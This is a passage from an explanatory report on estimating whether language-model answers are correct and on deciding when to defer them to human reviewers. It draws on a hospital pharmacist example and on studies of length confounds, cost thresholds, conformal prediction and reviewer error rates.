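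Nguyen argues that the estimator failed on trivia because it had learned which MMLU-Pro questions are hard. That knowledge applies to other models, which tend to get the same questions wrong, but not to trivia. However, this estimator isn't given the answer, so estimators that are may not fail in the same way. Xiao and colleagues' estimator and Pinocchio, which use both the question and the answer, could still rank answers on new datasets in familiar subjects.

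The hospital also cannot simply switch to the score that performed best, because that score requires token probabilities, which the strongest closed assistants do not provide. The one text-only measure in the test, word overlap between two replies, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro.

The format of the questions may matter as much as their subject. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained simple classifiers on 19 internal signals, using short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. One signal compares the model's attention to the prompt with its attention to its own reply. On Qwen3-8B, this signal's average AUROC was 0.82 on a new dataset in the same format, but 0.55 in a different format. A signal that combines disagreement between the model's layers with the entropy of its output fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. The signals ranked differently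 on a Gemma model, so a developer can't assume that the second signal always transfers better.

All 19 signals need access to a model's internals or token probabilities. Srey and colleagues also computed some of them by passing finished text through a second, open model, and the results were often competitive. A customer could do the same with a closed assistant's answers, but performance varied with the second model and the signal used.

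### How much of the ranking comes from length

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. An estimator can therefore rank answers well by detecting length, even if it has learned little else about correctness. Braun, Loose and colleagues (October 2026), in *U-Space*, measured this on three open reasoning models and four datasets covering exam questions, olympiad mathematics and trivia. They sorted the answers into ten groups by token count, calculated AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. This removes most of the advantage of knowing length.

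They also trained five kinds of estimator on one dataset at a time and applied them unchanged to the other three. Each used 256 labelled answers for training and 256 to choose its settings. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Score | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other datasets | Same dataset, length matched | Other datasets, length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
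| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Mass-mean scores an answer by where the model's internal state falls along the line between the average state for correct answers and the average for wrong ones. Feature-Gaps compares the model's internal states when it is told to be honest and when it is told to be dishonest. All five methods need access to the model's internals.

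Before matching, token count alone, with no training, had an AUROC of 0.69, better than four of the five transferred estimators. After matching, it fell to 0.52, little better than chance. Semantic entropy barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.66, so most of its information was about something other than length. Braun and colleagues' method, which uses internal states but needs no labels, fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

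The first three estimators lost about 0.15 in AUROC on new datasets before matching for length and almost as much after it, so length does not explain why they transferred badly. Mass-mean transferred best, but matching lowered its AUROC on new datasets by 0.06, so part of its performance there probably came from scoring shorter answers higher.

Such a preference can be useful. If an assistant writes more when it is wrong, length helps the pharmacists find errors. But length can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as a new instruction to be brief or a different reasoning setting. Braun and colleagues showed how this affects scores by inserting long counting sequences into Gemma 4's reasoning while keeping the question and answer the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens rose with every number inserted, while scores that average it drifted towards the low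 uncertainty of the predictable filler.

Text-only estimators may use length too, though they usually receive only the reply, not the reasoning. Length is unlikely to account for most of Pinocchio's ranking on closed assistants, since Pinocchio did much better there than reply length alone did. A hospital can run the same check on its own labelled answers, but it should use fewer groups. With 1,000 answers and 85 per cent accuracy, ten groups would contain about 15 errors each, while three would contain about 50.

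## Deferring uncertain answers to a human expert

Deferral means passing an answer to a person instead of accepting it. In the hospital, a deferred answer goes to a pharmacist. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do, how long a review takes, and how often the pharmacist is wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is correct, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer, h the cost of a review, and e the probability that the answer is wrong after the review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p)C on average, and reviewing it costs h + eC. The hospital should therefore accept when

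(1 − p)C < h + eC, or equivalently p > 1 − e − h/C.

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, an error costs 20, and the pharmacist is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the cut-off for accepting it without review is 1 − 0.05 − 1/20 = 0.90. An answer with p = 0.80 costs 4 units on average if the hospital accepts it and 2 if a pharmacist reviews it. At p = 0.96, accepting costs 0.8 units on average, while review still costs 2.

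The cut-off for each question should depend on how harmful an error would be. If the worst result is a badly timed vitamin tablet and C is 5, the cut-off falls to 0.75. For a question about an anticoagulant, with C at 200, it rises to 0.945. It cannot exceed 0.95, however serious the error, because above that point this pharmacist would introduce more mistakes than she removed.

In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) also argue for thresholds that reflect clinical consequences. They point out that a system that defers too readily can delay care, so h should include the patient's wait as well as the pharmacist's time. They recommend counting both the sound recommendations the system withheld and the weak ones it issued. They have not tested these proposals.

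The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, so a hospital that changes assistants has to recalibrate the estimator's scores before applying the rule.

### Working with a fixed number of reviews

The pharmacists in our example can review 60 answers a day, however many the rule recommends. Reviewing an answer saves (1 − p − e)C − h on average. If C, e and h are the same for every answer, the saving is largest where p is lowest, so the pharmacists should review the 60 answers with the lowest scores. The scores therefore need to rank the answers well, but they don't need to be calibrated.

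Calibration matters again when some errors are more serious than others. With e = 0.05 and h = 1, reviewing an answer with p = 0.70 and C = 5 saves 0.25 units. Reviewing one with p = 0.90 and C = 100 saves 4 units, so the expert should review it first even though it is more likely to be correct. This comparison requires calibrated probabilities, which a ranking doesn't provide. A hospital without them could instead reserve some reviews for answers about high-risk drugs and rank those answers separately from the rest.

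With a good ranking, the same number of reviews covers more of the wrong answers. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. If the ranking is good, the 200 least confident answers might include 100 of the wrong ones, while a random 200 would include about 30. The table again uses a 5 per cent pharmacist error rate and costs of 20 per error and 1 per review.

| Answers reviewed | Errors in unreviewed answers | Errors after review | Final accuracy | Total cost |
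|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 85% | 3,000 |
| 200 at random | 120 | 10 | 87% | 2,800 |
| 200 least confident | 50 | 10 | 94% | 1,400 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 2,000 |

Reviewing the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores gives almost the same accuracy as reviewing everything, with a fifth of the work. Of the 60 errors left, 50 are in answers that nobody checked, so even a perfect pharmacist would remove only the other 10.

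### An early test on medical exam questions

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) tested deferral on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The test used Flan-PaLM, the general model from which Google built Med-PaLM, the medical model introduced in the same paper. Flan-PaLM answered each question 41 times, and the researchers withheld its answer if too few of the replies agreed. When they withheld 45 per cent of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 82.5 per cent.

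Flan-PaLM's accuracy on all the questions was 67.6 per cent, using 11 replies each. If its accuracy was about the same with 41, the model was right on roughly half of the questions it deferred, and reviewing those would not have improved its answers. Of the answers it kept, 17.5 per cent were wrong, so under the hospital's rule at least some of the kept answers should have gone to a pharmacist. Singhal and colleagues described the analysis as preliminary, and no expert answered the deferred questions.

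### Putting a price on errors in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, and asked when those decisions should go to a human moderator.

The experiments used two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each pairing of a text with a label counts as a separate decision. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content. Six closed models from OpenAI and Google and three open models made the decisions, though two of the open models have no results on the texts.

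Each model had to reply with a single number for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the definition does not settle this case". Bachar and colleagues gave an estimator three groups of signals:

- the token probabilities of the possible replies, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy;
- the model's stated confidence, as a number and as a band from very low to very high;
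- two flags that show whether the model chose either of the inconclusive replies.

The estimator was a ridge regression, a weighted sum fitted with a penalty on large weights. Bachar and colleagues converted its output to a probability. They trained the estimator on about 3,500 decisions for the texts and 800 for the videos. They fixed the number of errors at 135 in the text test set, which had about 900 decisions, and at 45 in the video test set, which had about 300.

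The cost of a review was the time it took multiplied by moderators' hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error was the estimated business it would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. The table shows the results on texts, where "single signal" means whichever of the three probability measures did best.

| Model | AUROC, single signal | AUROC, estimator | Cost (reviews), single signal | Cost (reviews), estimator |
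|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | $132 (331) | $38 (148) |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | $74 (275) | $51 (151) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | $69 (258) | $45 (212) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | $122 (315) | $77 (227) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | $74 (248) | $41 (162) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | $97 (297) | $69 (238) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | $98 (84) | $56 (205) |

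The estimator had a lower cost for all seven models. For GPT-4o, the cost fell by almost a third while AUROC hardly changed, so most of that reduction probably came from a better cut-off rather than a better ranking.

The dollar figures overstate how profitable deferral was. The formula adds the cost of every missed error and every review, then subtracts the cost of each error a moderator catches. Catching an error already removes it from the missed errors, so the formula counts the benefit twice.

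We can undo this for GPT-4o mini. Trusting every decision costs $127, or about 94 cents for each of the 135 errors, which puts a review at about 60 cents. The published cost of $38 then implies that the 148 reviews caught about 95 errors and missed 40. Without the double counting, the cost is

40 × $0.94 + 148 × $0.60 ≈ $127,

the same as trusting every decision. Most of the other models come out higher. By the same method, the best single signal for GPT-4o mini costs about $230, so the estimator's saving over it is about 45 per cent, not the reported 71.

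The estimator still caught nearly as many errors as the single signal with fewer than half the reviews. Deferral saves little here because reviews are expensive relative to errors. With h/C = 0.64 and a perfect reviewer, a moderator should see only decisions with less than a 36 per cent chance of being correct. At the hospital's costs of 20 per error and 1 per review, the same 148 reviews and 40 missed errors would cost about 950 units, compared with 2,700 for trusting every decision.

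Results on the videos were less consistent. The estimator's cost for GPT-4o mini was $22, compared with $37 for the best single signal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cost fell from $51 to $40 although AUROC fell from 0.752 to 0.683. The estimator sent only 20 videos to review and, by the same arithmetic, caught about 8 of the 45 errors, which is too few for a hospital to accept the saving.

No moderator took part in the test. The calculation assumes that a person corrects every error that reaches review, so e is zero. The study also reports no test of an estimator trained on one model's decisions and applied to another's.

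### What remains without token probabilities

A customer of GPT-6 Astra could not compute the first group of signals. The extended version of Bachar and colleagues' paper lists the signals that need only text: the stated confidence, its band, and the two inconclusive flags.

They also removed each group of signals in turn. Removing the token probabilities, which leaves the version that Astra's customers could build, raised costs the most for most models on the text dataset. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5 to 15 per cent. The flags helped most with the two Gemini Flash-Lite models, although fewer than 5 per cent of the video decisions were inconclusive.

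The flags may also be useful because they indicate what kind of help a case needs. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with too little evidence to senior moderators and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the policy. In the hospital, a case flagged "the patient's weight is missing" should go back to the ward, while one flagged "the guideline does not cover this combination" needs a pharmacist and perhaps a new guideline.

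Stated confidence may work less well on current models. When Bachar and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before deciding, the models became more confident and less well calibrated. The researchers therefore reported results from direct answers at a temperature of zero, a setup that Astra's customers cannot reproduce.

### Why the rule depends on the expert

So far e has been the same for every answer, but pharmacists find some questions harder than others. Suppose two answers both have p = 0.80. One concerns a common antibiotic, on which the pharmacist errs 2 per cent of the time, so a review saves (0.20 − 0.02) × 20 − 1 = 2.6 units. The other concerns a rare cancer drug for a child, on which she errs 25 per cent of the time, so a review raises the chance of a wrong answer from 20 to 25 per cent. In the second case, the hospital should accept the assistant's answer or, better,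 find a specialist.

Experts may also have information that the model lacks. A pharmacist can call the ward or open a record that privacy rules keep from the assistant. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, note that this makes it hard to decide when to defer, because the system has to predict when that information would help without seeing it.

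People and models can complement each other even when both are very accurate. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared volunteers with an AI system at telling whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers were right 96.1 per cent of the time and the AI system 97.2 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two for each photograph would have raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent.

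Bondi and colleagues used the volunteers' past answers to set their deferral rule. They searched for the range of AI scores in which deferring to a person most improved the whole system's accuracy, while limiting the share of photographs deferred. A rule based only on the AI's accuracy would not need the volunteers' answers, but it could defer photographs that people judge no more accurately than the AI does.

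### Learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds

Instead of estimating p and then applying a cut-off, engineers can train a classifier to defer by itself. They add "defer" to its list of possible outputs. One common training penalty is

−log P(correct label) − β log P(defer),

where β controls how attractive deferral is. If the correct labels for a certain kind of image have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the penalty is lowest when the classifier's outputs are in proportion to q₁, q₂, … and β. The classifier therefore defers when β is larger than the highest q. This is the same as a confidence threshold at β. Learned deferral can go further only if its training also includes information about which cases the expert gets right.

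Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer whenever an uncertainty estimate passes a threshold. The simplest threshold method used the classifier's own output probability. Others measured how much predictions varied across several networks, or across random changes to one network. They tested the methods on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma.

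They measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma) on the images each method kept. If a method defers the right images, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more. Both learned methods improved at first, but one began to get worse at a deferral rate of about 15 per cent and the other at about 40 per cent. One had learned to defer images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes to the cost setting also caused large jumps in the number of images deferred.

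Three of the threshold methods behaved as intended, but one, MC Dropout, became less accurate the more it deferred. When the researchers added noise to the images, only two methods still worked as expected. One was SWAG, which samples many versions of a network from the later stages of its training. The other gave such small uncertainty values that choosing a threshold would be impractical.

On photographs from a camera not used for the main dataset, none of the classifiers was accurate enough for deferral to be worth testing, because an uncertainty threshold cannot make a model useful if it gets most new inputs wrong.

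This comparison provides moderate evidence for thresholds, from one dataset and two learned methods. No doctor read the deferred images, and neither learned method was trained on which images doctors read well, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage learned deferral could have. Thresholds are still more practical for the hospital because it cannot retrain a closed assistant to defer, though it could train a separate model to decide when to defer.

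### What conformal deferral guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right answer. An engineer runs a classifier on calibration examples with known labels and records how unlikely the classifier considered each correct label. From these records, the engineer finds a cut-off that all but a share α of the correct labels would pass. For a new case, the set contains every label that passes. It then satisfies

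P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, accept the classifier's answer if its prediction set has one label and defer if it has several. They also use the set to choose the expert. If the remaining labels are two types of skin lesion, they send the case to the expert who has been best at telling those two apart, even if another expert is more accurate overall.

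Bary and colleagues' method needs fewer expert labels than learned deferral. On a dataset of skin images, it used 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods, and was more accurate than all of them with two of the three classifiers. However, the experts for these images were simulated, with accuracies between 14 and 80 per cent.

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it does not limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose α is 0.10, and 600 of 1,000 cases get a set with one label and are accepted. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the correct label. If all 100 are among the 600, about 17 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

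An assistant that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, but the hospital could apply the same idea to an estimator's scores. Pharmacists would mark randomly sampled answers until they had found 99 wrong ones, and the hospital would set the cut-off at the 95th lowest score among those 99. If the next wrong answer comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the cut-off is at most 5 per cent. If the assistant is 85 per cent accurate, pharmacists would need to mark about 660 answers to find 99 wrong ones.

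The guarantee depends on the new answers coming from the same process as the marked ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new answers together would not change the probabilities. Changing the model breaks this condition. The new assistant's errors may score higher than the old one's, so far more than 5 per cent of them could pass the cut-off. Pharmacists would have to mark a fresh random sample of the new assistant's answers to restore the guarantee.

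### How well experts handle the hard cases

The batch example assumed that the pharmacist errs as rarely on deferred answers as on ordinary ones. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Its participants, who had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles, had to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. In a small trial without AI help, all five participants were right about a short contract and four were right about a long one.

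The researchers then gave 43 participants only cases that the AI model had got wrong, and warned them that it was probably mistaken. Across 73 responses, the participants' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 34.2 per cent. Some of the dataset's labels were also wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 cases and changed 11 labels, which raised the participants' score on the 29 cases from 34.9 to 79.4 per cent. The revised score may be too high, because the researcher changed labels only where a participant's reasoning seemed convincing.

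So the real error rate was probably much lower than the first figure, but well above the estimate from the small trial. If the hospital's pharmacists erred on 20 per cent of the deferred answers, the batch would end with 90 errors instead of 60, an accuracy of 91 per cent. The cut-off for accepting an answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. A hospital should therefore measure e on flagged answers rather than on a general competence test.

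The study also shows how much time deferral could save. The AI model was wrong on 237 of 2,091 cases. At the average of 212 seconds per case, reviewing only those would take 14 hours, compared with 123 hours for all the cases. But that saving would require a perfect way to find the errors. The best deferral model the researchers trained, based on GPT-3.5, found only 30 per cent of the errors. GPT-4o, given 30 examples, found 17.5 per cent.

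### Whether reviewers should see the model's answer first

Before that test, the same researchers had people decide every case under a time limit, with the AI model's help. In all five versions of the task, participants scored at least 9.6 points below the model alone. When the model was wrong, participants were right at most 28 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in at least 80 per cent of cases. Some matches would happen by chance, since there were only three possible answers, but the rate is high enough to suggest that the model's answer influenced participants.

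Bondi and colleagues isolated this effect with 198 online participants who were not wildlife experts. Each judged 80 photographs that the AI system had deferred. The screen showed a notice that the system had deferred, the system's prediction, both, or neither. People were more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred, and less accurate when they saw its prediction.

The choice of photographs helps explain the harm. The researchers balanced them so that the system was right on half, which made its prediction no better than a coin toss. Deferred answers may be similar in practice, since half of the 200 least confident answers in the batch example are wrong. On a set where the model is usually right, seeing its answer might do less harm or even help.

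Bondi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses after receiving incorrect advice. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) add that people differ in how much a model's score influences them, so one pharmacist's error rate may not apply to another.

The hospital could tell its pharmacists that an answer has been flagged, have them work out the dose themselves, and only then show them the assistant's version. This takes longer than checking a dose on the screen. If it doubled h from 1 to 2 and e stayed the same, the cut-off would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. With C = 20, the independent check would then be worth the extra time only if it lowered e by at least 5 percentage points.

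### Workload and the missing trial

Fatigue could raise e as the number of reviews grows. Bary and colleagues describe workload limits as important for avoiding mistakes from tiredness, and Alves and colleagues include such limits in their method for assigning cases. But Alves and colleagues used simulated experts, and none of these studies measured how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a long shift.

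None of these studies used a transferred estimator to choose which answers people reviewed. Bondi and colleagues used scores from the same AI system that made the predictions, and the contract researchers used the known labels to pick out the errors. The tests of transferred estimators did not involve human reviewers. Xiao and colleagues, for example, calculated how many answers a user could accept at 5 per cent risk, but did not send the rest to an expert.

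The combination could behave differently from either part. If the hospital moved to an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, a day's 300 answers would contain about 15 errors. Even if an estimator placed 10 of them among the 60 flagged answers, pharmacists would find nothing wrong with five out of six flagged answers, and might start to check less carefully. The hospital could test for this by adding a few answers with known errors to the queue at different times of day and counting how many the pharmacists catch. It would correct any they miss before the answers reach a ward.
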